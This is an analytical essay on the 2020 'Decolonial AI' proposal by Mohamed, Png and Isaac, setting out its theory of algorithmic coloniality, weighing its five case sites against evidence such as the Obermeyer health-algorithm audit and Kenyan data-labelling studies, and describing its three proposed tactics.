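# Decolonial AI: the 2020 proposal by Mohamed, Png and Isaac

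## The theory behind the proposal

Decolonial AI is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) research that uses the history of colonialism, the rule of one people over another's land, labour and institutions, to anticipate whom a new system will harm. The name comes from *Decolonial AI*, a paper published in July 2020 in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argued that patterns of power from the colonial period persist in how people build, use and govern AI, and that researchers who know this history can foresee harms. Their paper is theoretical and involved no experiments or data collection. They set out a vocabulary, used it to analyse five present-day practices, and proposed three tactics for changing how researchers work.

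### From a campus protest to a journal article

In March 2015, students at the University of Cape Town began a campaign called "Rhodes Must Fall", demanding that the university remove its statue of Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and coloniser who had given the land for the campus. In a lecture at University College London, Habib (2016) traced this campaign and the protests against tuition fees later that year to two problems, alienation and access, and called the combined protests the largest student movement since South African democracy began in 1994.

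Shakir Mohamed, a South African researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind in London, began to wonder what colonial legacies remained in his own field. In an October 2018 blog post, he called on researchers to "decolonise artificial intelligence". MIT Technology Review's *The problems AI has today go back centuries* (2020) traces the paper to that question and the blog post that followed.

Mohamed was more hesitant in the post than this suggests, and described himself as conflicted. He questioned whether the new word was useful when researchers were already working on fairness, transparency and safety under those names. He quoted the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, for whom decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life and is not a metaphor for other social improvements. He also complained that people used the word as a political symbol, and that it distracted from "transformation",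 the slower work of changing institutions. He was partly won over because formerly colonised countries had already tried ways of recovering ownership of their land and their thinking, and AI researchers could learn from them.

His two co-authors were William Isaac, a fellow research scientist at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at Oxford. Png had been an intern with DeepMind's ethics team and had advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*. The journal received the manuscript on 16 January 2020, accepted it on 26 May and put it online on 12 July. The acceptance came one day after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The protests that followed shaped how readers took the paper, but the writing was under way before Floyd's death, according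 to Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac published in a personal capacity, with a disclaimer that their views were not necessarily DeepMind's. The paper did not visibly harm their careers. *Critical Science RG* (2025), a set of reading-group slides from Mila, the Montreal AI institute, lists Mohamed as a director for research at Google DeepMind and Isaac as its head of ethics research.

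### Values, codes and foresight

Mohamed, Png and Isaac begin with a distinction from the philosophy of science between epistemic and contextual values. Epistemic values are the standards by which scientists judge whether a claim is true, such as internal consistency, falsifiability and generality. Contextual values are moral, social or personal concerns. They report a strong consensus that contextual values have a legitimate place in science, above all in choosing what to study and what to do with the results. Few people would deny, for example, that a decision to fund cancer research rests partly on a wish to cure cancer. Whether such values may also influence how scientists weigh evidence is a harder and more contested question, but the paper's argument does not depend on the answer.

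Scientists have written contextual values into rules before. After abuses such as the US Public Health Service's study at Tuskegee, where doctors watched Black men with syphilis and left them untreated, research ethics came to rest on the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the Helsinki declaration of 1964 and the Belmont principles of 1978. These codes led to three minimum standards for research on people: respect for their autonomy, benefit over harm, and a just distribution of risk. Mohamed, Png and Isaac regard the codes as a milestone but find them inadequate, because they miss new kinds of harm and fit poorly with the lives of under-represented groups. They see a further gap in early lists of AI principles, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, because the drafters did not ask whose values the principles represented.

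The theory relies heavily on one example. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used American algorithm for choosing patients for extra medical support discriminated against Black patients. Its designers had used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. But spending understates need wherever a group has had less access to care, so the algorithm turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white ones. Health systems wanted value for money, and this contextual value influenced the technical choice of which quantity to predict, so the discrimination could arise without anyone intending it.

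The example illustrates the point about values well, but it gives less support to the paper's next step, because Obermeyer's team found the bias by applying statistical tools to an algorithm already in use. Mohamed and colleagues want to notice such problems earlier through foresight, which they define as the attempt to understand how choices made today shape the future. Sociotechnical foresight considers the technology together with the society that builds and uses it. Other ethicists had proposed adding principles to the list or examining more closely how existing principles conflict in practice. Mohamed and colleagues proposed borrowing from "critical science", their name for a loose family of disciplines used to identify the cultural assumptions underlying a field and who gains power from them.

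The argument so far gives no reason to pick colonial history over, say, feminist theory or labour economics. Mohamed, Png and Isaac partly grant this, since they describe decolonial studies as entangled with critical work on race, gender and law. Their case for putting colonialism at the centre depends on the claim that its patterns of power persist today, even though colonialism itself has ended.

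### What survives colonialism

The scholars whom the paper follows distinguish colonialism from coloniality. Maldonado-Torres gives the standard distinction in *On the Coloniality of Being* (2007). Colonialism is a political and economic relation in which one nation's sovereignty rests on the power of another. Coloniality is the set of long-standing patterns of power that grew out of colonialism and continue to define culture, labour, knowledge and relations between people after colonial administration ends.

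The idea goes back to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who wrote of the "coloniality of power" and located it in control over four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity (what counts as knowledge and how people come to see themselves). Quijano tied this pattern to the conquest of the Americas, where, in his account, the conquerors recast the difference between themselves and the conquered as one of "race" and organised slavery, serfdom and other forms of labour around capital and a world market.

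Png made the practical point to Engadget by asking how anyone could make sense of the effect of predictive policing on African Americans without knowing the history of slavery. Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The history explains why the data look as they do, which a purely technical account leaves out.

The concept's weakness is its breadth. In its best-known statement, Maldonado-Torres finds coloniality in books, academic standards, common sense and people's aspirations, and writes that modern people breathe it "all the time and everyday". If coloniality is everywhere, its presence cannot show that one AI system is more dangerous than another. To be useful to an engineer, the concept has to be narrowed to a specific pattern, where it occurs and how it is passed on.

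If colonialism and coloniality are different, undoing them must differ too. Territorial decolonisation ends colonial rule, while structural decolonisation tries to undo the colonial patterns that remain in economics, language, culture and thought. Mohamed and colleagues say explicitly that they are concerned with the structural kind. Tuck and Yang had warned against this broader use of "decolonisation".

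The paper then distinguishes three views of what structural decolonisation requires. Mohamed had used the same three in his blog post, where he credited them to Jonathan Jansen's 2017 book on South African universities.

On the decentring view, people should stop treating the West as the point of reference and rebuild knowledge around their own histories and problems. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o took this position when he argued for replacing English as the unquestioned language of teaching. On the additive-inclusive view, people should keep existing knowledge and include other kinds alongside it. For example, a science course could keep its usual material and add African and Asian contributions to science. On the engagement view, researchers should ask where a piece of knowledge came from, whom it leaves out and whose interests it serves. Someone assembling a medical dataset would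 start by considering the patients who are missing from the records because they never reached a clinic.

The three views have different goals. A strict decentrer might want an African laboratory to drop a Silicon Valley research agenda altogether, while an additive reformer would want it to contribute to that agenda on better terms. In 2018 Mohamed thought the engagement view was the most relevant to AI, and the 2020 paper's emphasis on critical questioning is broadly in line with that view. Later work in computing has also tended to avoid outright rejection. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of colonial content on online platforms, states that a decolonial approach does not require giving up existing technologies, and that both Indigenous and Western knowledge can inform it.

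### From data colonialism to algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed, Png and Isaac apply this history to technology companies using two older terms, metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre of power, and its periphery is the places or people subject to its decisions, who may contest them. Dependency theory holds that some countries are poor today, and rely on richer ones, because of the colonial relation between metropole and periphery. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that some practices in AI development partly continue the old relations between states, and that technology corporations could themselves count as metropoles, with consumers and civic society at the periphery.

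Mohamed, Png and Isaac use "metropole" and "periphery" both to make a historical claim and as an analogy, and they don't mark when they switch, so the reader has to keep track of which is meant. When a firm in a former colonial power hires cheap labour in a former colony, dependency theory offers an explanation of why the labour is cheap and why the workers speak the firm's language. A consumer in London is also at the periphery of a large technology company, in the sense of having no say in its decisions, but a colonial past doesn't explain that. In this case the metropole is an analogy for concentrated power.

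The closest predecessor of their theory is "data colonialism", which the communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed in their 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*. They argue that today's companies take human life in the form of data, much as historical colonisers took land and labour. The companies record people's activities and relationships and turn the records into a commodity. In their view, whoever controls the collection of this raw material holds a colonial kind of power.

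In their 2020 paper, Mohamed and colleagues use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms, as they interact across societies, affect the allocation of resources, people's social and political behaviour, and systems that already discriminate. The term shifts attention from the taking of data to what algorithms then do. They also extend it to the labour markets that AI creates, to relations between states, and to the debate over AI ethics itself. The extension matters because a person can suffer from an algorithm that holds no data about them, and a country can suffer from AI rules that it had no part in writing.

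Under this heading the authors name three forms of harm:

- Algorithmic oppression is the extension, through automated and data-driven systems, of one social group's unjust subordination and another's privilege.
- Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the institutions and industries around algorithmic tools take advantage of people, often already marginalised ones, by unfair means and for lopsided gain.
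- Algorithmic dispossession occurs when regulatory policies in the digital economy concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them.

Because the definitions include the words "unjust" and "unfair", anyone who calls a labelling contract exploitative must first show, on other grounds, that its terms are unfair. Mohamed, Png and Isaac sort five present-day practices under the three headings and call them sites of coloniality, meaning cases of structural inequality that "can be contextualised historically as colonial continuities". This standard is easy to meet, because many inequalities can be put in such a context and the wording does not require anyone to show that the colonial past caused them.

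Other theorists have since developed the idea in different ways. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in the same journal, apply it to the production of AI systems and the hierarchies of extraction behind them. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, adds the ecological criticism that AI intensifies the consumption of energy and natural resources, which none of the three harms in the 2020 proposal directly covers. Mollema also prefers a different account of decolonisation, the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's idea of "disenclosure", which here means abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that the making of AI in the West creates or reinforces.

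The concept of data colonialism is still disputed. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, an essay of 1 December, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the globe for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They see both in the training of language models on the work of writers, artists and musicians, and in the land and resources that AI infrastructure consumes. The historian Quinn Slobodian argues that colonialism is at most a loose metaphor for digital technology, and that it distracts from the ordinary capitalism of the AI industry. "Capitalism is not dead, nor do we live in literal empires," as he puts it. Couldry and Mejias reply that capitalism still orders the world, and that they are tracing the colonial continuities that led to its present stage.

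This reply is a large concession. If both sides agree that these firms are capitalist and act as capitalist firms do, the word "colonial" is useful only if it explains something that "capitalist" does not. The two principles are too general to provide that explanation. Without the global scale, they would also fit the enclosure of common land in England, where landowners took a shared resource and had a theory of why this was improvement. Better evidence for continuity would be harms that follow the geography of former empires more closely than poverty or weak regulation alone would explain.

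### Limits, and the claim to foresight

Mohamed and colleagues admit that their approach has limits. Careless use of metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude binaries such as "West and the rest" or "powerful and oppressed". They also warn against grand historical narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. Mohamed had already objected to the "them-vs-us" story in 2018, and he kept that part of his earlier reservations in the paper.

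As a remedy, Mohamed, Png and Isaac recommend adding other methods, including economic analysis, Frantz Fanon's psychological writing, and the literary critic Edward Said's contrapuntal analysis, which considers the perspectives of coloniser and colonised together. This would help against the binaries, but less with the problem of speaking for others, which depends on who is speaking. Two of the three authors worked for a company that is a metropole by their own description, and the paper reports no consultation with the communities it discusses.

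The paper's subtitle makits largest claim by presenting decolonial theory as a form of foresight. Isaac told MIT Technology Review that the framework offers "a new grammar and vocabulary" for discussing why these problems matter and what to do about them. The same article reports a stronger claim, that the framework helps predict and mitigate harms. A vocabulary can be useful even if it doesn't help people predict anything, so the two claims need different support.

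The history of Rhodes's British South Africa Company illustrates the difference. In *Colonialismo de datos*, Couldry and Mejías (2026) describe how the company ran telegraph wires through Ndebele land in the late nineteenth century. King Lobengula's advisers suspected that the white men meant to tie up the king with the wires, and asked why anyone would need them when drums and smoke signals already carried messages over long distances. In 1893 the company went to war with the Ndebele, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing the copper, and the telegraph helped it move its troops. By 1930 European immigrants, who made up 5% of the population, held about half of the country's territory.

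The advisers were wrong about the mechanism, but they were right to distrust the purpose. They asked what the newcomers wanted the wires for, and colonial history gives many good reasons to ask the same about any new infrastructure. In this sense the theory does what Mohamed, Png and Isaac hope, because engineers can use it to ask who can refuse a system and who profits from it, which benchmarks don't cover.

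But Couldry and Mejías chose the story knowing how it ended. People have distrusted many technologies that did them no harm, and we can't tell from a history of justified suspicions how often suspicion is justified. A theory also isn't enough to show that its predictions are right, or that they are right for the reason it gives. Suppose someone uses it to predict that companies will try out risky software in former colonies, and they do. Weak data-protection law would have led to the same prediction. A defender can answer, with dependency theory, that the law is weak because of colonial rule, and this may well be true. The colonial past would then be the deeper cause, but a forecaster who had never heard of coloniality could predict just as well by reading the data-protection laws.

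Testing the claim that the theory helps people foresee harm would require written predictions made before a system's release. One group of reviewers would use the theory to predict whom the system would harm and how, and a second group would do so without it. Someone would later compare both sets of predictions with what happened.

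## The five cases offered as evidence

Mohamed and colleagues offer five present-day practices as sites of coloniality: algorithmic decision systems, "ghost work", beta-testing, AI governance and international development. They treat each one briefly and rely on other people's research and reporting, so the strength of the cases depends on that work and on evidence that has emerged since 2020.

### Decision systems

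The first site covers software that helps officials decide whom to police and who gets a public service. Mohamed and colleagues list Delhi's predictive policing system, national identity schemes in India and Kenya, and many American tools, including hate-speech filters that flag Black vernacular as toxic. They see these harms as continuing a colonial history of taking from people because of their race, and they want the analysis to reach beyond North American and European ideas of identity. But they don't examine any of these systems in detail. The health-care algorithm in their introduction is a better test because it has published numbers.

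The algorithm that Obermeyer's team audited in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) chose patients for a programme of support from nurses and social workers. It gave each patient a risk score. It automatically put forward patients in the 97th percentile or above, while doctors had a say in the decision for those from the 55th to the 96th, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

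The score predicted future medical costs, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Suppose, for illustration, that American health care spends 80% as much on a Black patient as on an equally sick white one. A Black patient would then have to be 25% sicker (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) to cost the same and get the same score. In the actual data, Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the algorithm put forward automatically, and Obermeyer's team calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

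The data came from only one academic hospital, and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. But the algorithm's manufacturer then found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which cut one measure of the bias by more than 80%.

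None of this required a theory of colonialism. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, classify the case as "label bias", which arises when an algorithm learns to predict a poor measure of what matters. They conclude that designers can sometimes prevent or fix it by choosing carefully what the algorithm predicts.

In the same issue of *Science* as the audit, Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton, made the case for adding the history. She pointed out that segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance had shaped the records that such tools depend on (Benjamin, in *Assessing risk, automating racism*). Obermeyer's team had written in the audit that "something about the interactions" of Black patients with the health-care system reduced their use of care, and Benjamin wanted them to name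 racism as the reason.

Her objection matters in practice because an engineer who blames the label will change only the label. More Black patients will then get into the programme, but if hospitals undertreat Black patients, they'll go on doing so outside it, and the engineer will have no reason to look there. Knowing the history therefore widens the search for remedies, but designers may not need it to find the fault. Coots and colleagues warn that a diabetes model trained on patients' reported diagnoses would underestimate the risk for groups with less access to health care. This is the same kind of error, and they spotted it by asking what the label measures.

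The relevant history is also mostly that of Jim Crow, the American system of legal segregation. Mohamed and colleagues connect American racism to colonialism through the global history of race and capitalism. That connection is reasonable, but American history alone explains the numbers for this algorithm.

### Ghost work

Ghost workers label the images and text that many AI systems learn from. Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that this work can bring economic development and flexible hours, but that it pays very little and comes with few protections. They note that many of the workers live in former colonies, and they see a colonial pattern in how companies send the work to places where colonial history has left people poor and labour law weak.

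Muldoon and Wu developed this into an argument about the "colonial supply chain" of AI. The chain begins with the mining of metals such as tantalum, about 60% of which comes from Africa. It continues with component assembly, mostly in Asia, and data labelling in poorer countries, while the well-paid software jobs and the profits stay mainly in the West. They trace this pattern to the colonial division of labour that Quijano described, which reserved waged work and powerful posts for white people.

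This is more specific than a complaint about low pay, because it predicts where in the chain low pay should occur. The geography fits that prediction only loosely. The United States has one of the largest concentrations of people doing small online labelling tasks, and Japan, a former colonial power, is among the countries that assemble components.

Some of the best recent evidence on pay comes from Kenya, much of it about Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Fairwork had counted promises in the earlier score but counted only what Sama had put into practice in the later one, so the drop doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was about $238, which was above the legal minimum but below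 independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's own calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants. The firm offered no permanent contracts, and workers described "benching", a wait between contracts without wages or benefits. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator at a US-based outsourcing firm in Nairobi said she had spent months at a time on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food.

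WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of Kenyan data workers with similar results. About 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs. But only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

Neither sample is representative. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, whom it found through unions, other contacts and a public call after Sama declined to give it access to its sites. WageIndicator received 57 responses, collected while more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs because Meta had ended its contract with Sama. Small samples like these can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

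The study with the strongest design is more favourable to the jobs. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft ran a randomised trial in partnership with Sama, reported in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021). Of 1,115 young applicants for the firm's free training course, they assigned 281 to a control group, 286 to the training alone, and 548 to the training plus a referral for a job at Sama. About two and a half years later, the referral group earned 37% more than the control group and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, although only about half of its members had ever worked at Sama. The gain in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men. Training alone brought no clear benefit, so the gains seem to have come from the jobs.

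These findings are compatible because Atkin and colleagues compared a Sama job with whatever else young people in Nairobi could find, while Fairwork compared it with a standard of decent work. A job can raise someone's income by a third and still not pay enough to support a family. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries took a similar view in an interview for Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026). The interviewer described the situation as "neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence".

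A trial of this kind takes the local alternatives as given. Mohamed, Png and Isaac want to know why those alternatives are so poor, and colonial history does bear on that question.

### Beta-testing

Software companies routinely test early versions of products on real users, but Mohamed and colleagues are concerned with organisations that do this abroad because the other country lacks safeguards or because the test would be illegal at home. They call this "ethics dumping", a term from research ethics for exporting harmful or unethical research to vulnerable people or poorer countries. The colonial precedent is the British empire's use of its colonies to test new medical and scientific practices.

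Mohamed, Png and Isaac's main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. They write that the firm tested and developed tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. They also write that it chose Nigeria and Kenya partly for their weak data-protection laws.

The dates don't support the claim that the firm tested its tools on Kenyans before using them in the West. Kenya voted in August 2017, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and the United States had elected Donald Trump that November. Kenya could have been a further market for methods the firm was already using in the West, but that would be a different wrong. The Nigerian election did come before both Western votes. However, this doesn't establish that the firm carried its tools from Nigeria to America, and Mohamed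 and colleagues give no further evidence that it did.

Part of the example is still valid after the correction. Mohamed and colleagues ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies, which is a good question whichever election came first.

Their two other examples each took place within a single country. The data company Palantir worked with the New Orleans police on predictive tools without public approval, and the surveillance that followed fell disproportionately on African Americans. In New Zealand, the government's use of predictive algorithms in child welfare initially targeted Māori, the country's Indigenous people. Mohamed and colleagues give this case one sentence, though it has perhaps the most direct colonial link of any in the paper, since the state that used the algorithms grew out of the government that colonised Māori.

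To distinguish ethics dumping from ordinary testing abroad, an investigator would need evidence of why the organisation chose the location, such as internal messages about weak regulation or a law at home that would have blocked the test.

### Who writes the rules

Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed the world's AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. Mohamed, Png and Isaac interpret the gap as a case of metropoles setting norms for the periphery. They worry that poorer countries will end up with rules that don't suit their needs, and that the countries which moved first will keep their advantage.

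Jobin's team described the imbalance in terms of wealth, writing that "more economically developed countries are shaping this debate more than others". Many poor countries are former colonies, so the economic and colonial explanations predict much the same pattern of influence. Their predictions differ for a country like Singapore, a former British colony that is now rich and has published its own AI guidance. One country is little evidence, but a proper comparison would need to include such cases.

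At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, several developing countries, including India, Indonesia and South Africa, refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the text did not reflect these countries' interests and priorities. The refusal supports their claim that richer states had shaped the terms, but it also shows the limits of the comparison with empire, because a colony could not have declined to sign. Large states such as India can stay out of an agreement, but small ones may find this much harder. Mohamed and colleagues quote a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will have to become economic dependents of whichever country supplies most of their AI software, China or the United States. If Lee is right, China, which foreign empires once partly occupied, will be one of the new metropoles.

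In 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series of international AI meetings held in the Global South. A host has some say over the agenda and guest list, which is a real change from the position Mohamed and colleagues described. But a country can host a meeting, or send a large delegation, without much influence over the standards companies then follow. Better measures of influence would be who drafted the texts and whose objections changed them. Png addressed participation in her 2022 proposals on governance.

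### AI for development

The last site is the use of AI for social and economic development. Mohamed and colleagues blame the failure of earlier technology projects on paternalism, the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself, and "predatory inclusion", or bringing people into a system on terms that harm them. They recommend that communities help develop the systems meant for them.

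A trial in Sierra Leone, a former British colony, can help examine this warning. The comparison is this report's own, since the 2020 paper predates the trial and Google did not present the trial as an answer to decolonial criticism. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. With the support of the country's education ministry, the company and its partner Fab AI asked teachers to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model, in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks.

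The trial enrolled 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms, half of them in the control group. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the tool raised maths scores by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029), roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. This "intent-to-treat" estimate counts every student in the classrooms assigned to use the tool, including the 31% who never engaged with it. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

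The American company's system did help students in a former colony, so the warning about paternalism doesn't mean that such projects are bound to fail. But paternalism is a complaint about who decides. A parent who overrules a grown child may be right about what is good for them, and the child still has grounds to object. Test scores can't show whether Sierra Leoneans chose the goal, or whether their schools could later drop the tool without losing something they had come to rely on. The ministry's support and the teachers' part in the lessons partly address these concerns. Google writes in *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* that progress is most powerful when "built with educators and communities, not just for them". This is close to what Mohamed and colleagues recommend, although teachers have less control when they work on a trial than when they share in designing the product.

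The students who were already strongest gained the most, which is the central result in The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). This bears on another of the paper's concerns, the unequal distribution of benefits. If the pattern holds at a larger scale, the tool could raise average scores while widening the gap between students. A tutoring program could have this problem in any country, whatever the country's colonial past.

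### Resemblance and cause

Mohamed, Png and Isaac chose their five sites because the sites fit the theory. These cases illustrate the theory and make abstract terms like "algorithmic dispossession" easier to apply. But they can't test it, because the researchers did not look for cases that might contradict it, such as a former colony where the expected harm never appeared, or the same harm in a place with no colonial past.

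A later case of this kind comes from Kenya, where Chinese AI companies have been hiring labellers through WhatsApp groups and ranking their performance daily to keep up the pressure, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, called the arrangement the absolute peak of digital colonialism. The relationship resembles a colonial one, but China never ruled Kenya, so an explanation that depends on ties between a former empire and its colony doesn't cover it.

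Dependency theory offers an answer. If British rule left Kenya with cheap, English-speaking labour and weak enforcement of labour law, any foreign buyer can take advantage of these, including a Chinese one. Colonialism then explains why the workers are in a weak position but doesn't explain who exploits it. Mohamed and colleagues cite work by Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego that ties present economic inequality to past colonial activity, which supports the first step of this argument. Linking that inequality to the terms of a labelling contract would need separate evidence.

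The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to this style of explanation. In his 2022 book *Against Decolonisation*, he argues that scholars now apply the idea of decolonisation to almost everything, and that by tracing Africa's present to colonialism, they give too little weight to the choices Africans themselves have made before, during and since colonial rule.

Kenya's labelling industry illustrates his point. Fairwork notes that President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, and that the Kenyan parliament has been considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations. Thirty-five workers have challenged the bill in court. Kenyan politicians are making these decisions, and Kenyan voters can hold them responsible. An account that linked the British empire directly to Meta would leave out these politicians, voters and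 workers.

But using a colonial explanation doesn't require anyone to treat Africans as passive. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, a report on the Kenyan workers who train AI, one speaker calls Apple and Meta "the British imperialist companies of today" and uses the comparison to call for solidarity. Kinyua does much the same when she speaks of digital colonialism. Both are Africans who have chosen the colonial comparison as a means of organising. Their choice doesn't make the comparison accurate, though, and Táíwò's objection still applies to any history of the industry in which only foreigners make decisions.

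## The three tactics and the studies that apply them

Mohamed and colleagues end their paper with three tactics for changing how AI researchers work: critical technical practice, reverse tutelage, and the renewal of affective and political communities. They say the tactics are not a conclusive method, and they offer no checklist and no test of whether a team has succeeded. This section illustrates the tactics with a hypothetical team building a filter that scores online comments for abuse and hides the worst of them.

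### Critical technical practice

Philip Agre used the term "critical technical practice" in 1997 for technical work that also examines its own hidden assumptions. People who work this way keep building systems and treat criticism as part of the job. Mohamed, Png and Isaac contrast this with impact assessment that a team completes as a secondary task. They discuss the practice in five areas: fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance.

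Fairness researchers often choose a mathematical definition and adjust the system to satisfy it. A team building a comment filter might require that it wrongly hide the same share of harmless comments from men as from women. Mohamed and colleagues object that what counts as fair depends partly on politics and social conditions, so a classifier can satisfy a definition and still discriminate. The team would therefore ask who chose the groups, and whether speakers of a minority dialect get any protection if nobody included them. Some newer measures, including ones that use causal models, take more account of context. With a causal measure, the team could test whether a comment's score would change if its writer had expressed the same thought in another dialect.

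In AI safety, Mohamed, Png and Isaac take up the specification problem, a mismatch between what designers want a system to do and what it does. For example, a team may build a filter to remove abuse, but the filter may have learned to remove certain words, including words that a minority uses about itself. Correcting the mismatch is a technical job, but the team would also have to ask whose idea of abuse it started from.

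Mohamed and colleagues want diversity because it forces a team to confront its own assumptions about power and culture. By this standard, hiring a speaker of the minority dialect achieves little if she has no influence over the design. Companies, by contrast, often defend diverse hiring on the grounds that mixed teams perform better. On policy, Mohamed and colleagues welcome efforts to develop AI locally in countries such as Uganda, Ghana and Sierra Leone, but point out that the international organisations supporting these efforts are still based in the metropoles.

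For Mohamed, Png and Isaac, resistance includes using AI to expose injustice. They cite a 2019 study in which Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi looked for disparities by race, gender and type of insurance in patients' deaths and in psychiatric readmissions within 30 days. A comment moderation team could likewise search its past decisions for the groups whose harmless comments it had removed most often.

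Little of this depends on colonial history. Fairness researchers were already working on causal measures, and safety researchers on specification. The history mainly helps a team choose which groups to check first, since no team can check them all.

### Reverse tutelage

Colonial powers also learned from the people they ruled, whose uprisings and campaigns changed opinion in the colonizing countries. Mohamed and colleagues call this "reverse tutelage" and want AI researchers to bring it about deliberately through dialogue, documentation and design.

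Dialogue can reveal that a team's basic concepts don't apply well elsewhere. The scholar Payal Arora argues that research on digital privacy relies disproportionately on evidence from white, middle-class people in the West. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) repeats one of Arora's examples: for some South Africans, the government's Smart ID recalls the Population Registration Act, which the apartheid government used to segregate people by race. A designer who thinks of privacy only as control over personal data could miss this association.

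Documentation is the most concrete part of the proposal. A datasheet records what a dataset contains and leaves out, and a model card gives similar information about a trained system. In the 2019 paper that introduced model cards, Mitchell and colleagues used a toxicity-scoring system as an example, much like the imaginary team's filter. People affected by the system exposed its limitations, and later releases brought documented improvements.

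In this example, a system changed because its developer learned from its users. But the users found the faults after the product was already in use, and there is no sign in the example that they had a say in which ones the developer fixed. The improvements also came before the decolonial proposal, and Mohamed and colleagues concede that solutions like these may not have come from a critical viewpoint.

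On design, they recommend established ways of involving the public, such as citizens' juries, where members of the public deliberate about a technology, and participatory action research, where a community helps run the study.

In a follow-up essay for Boston Review, the three authors warn that the idea of participation may achieve little unless people define it precisely. They write that some projects merely repackage ordinary data work, such as annotation, as participation. Suppose the comment team pays dialect speakers to label ten thousand comments under rules it has already written. The speakers take part only as labellers. They would have real influence if they could rewrite the rules. Isaac and Mohamed returned to the problem in a 2022 paper with Abeba Birhane and others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes that paper as finding that formal inclusion does not give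 people real power over design, deployment or evaluation.

### Affective and political communities

An affective community is an alliance built on friendship and solidarity instead of ownership or charity. Mohamed and colleagues take the idea from the literary scholar Leela Gandhi, who called friendship a "lost trope of anticolonial thought".

In practice, a research team's solidarity differs from charity mostly in what the community can refuse. A charitable team builds the filter it believes a community needs, while a team acting in solidarity supports people who are already organising for themselves and accepts that they may reject the filter. Mohamed and colleagues want communities to be able to contest a technology, obtain redress for its harms and reverse its introduction.

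Mohamed, Png and Isaac recommend supporting existing grassroots groups, including the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning gathering that Mohamed co-founded, and Data for Black Lives, an American network of activists and scientists. They don't describe any system or decision that these groups changed.

Masakhane, a grassroots collective that develops machine translation for African languages, is a clearer example of what such a community can produce. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) credits it with defining problems from communities' needs and treating speakers as experts. The paper also describes a Ghanaian project that collected about 5,000 hours of validated speech in five languages, with separate roles for speakers, validators and transcribers. These projects show that the tactic is workable, but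 not that the proposal inspired anyone. Masakhane's members published their own participatory method in 2020, the same year as the proposal.

### Citation and use

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* mentions the proposal in only one sentence, as part of a survey of unequal power in African AI. Zhang and Lu use it more fully in *Pluriversal Alignment*, where they build their criticism of AI alignment around algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

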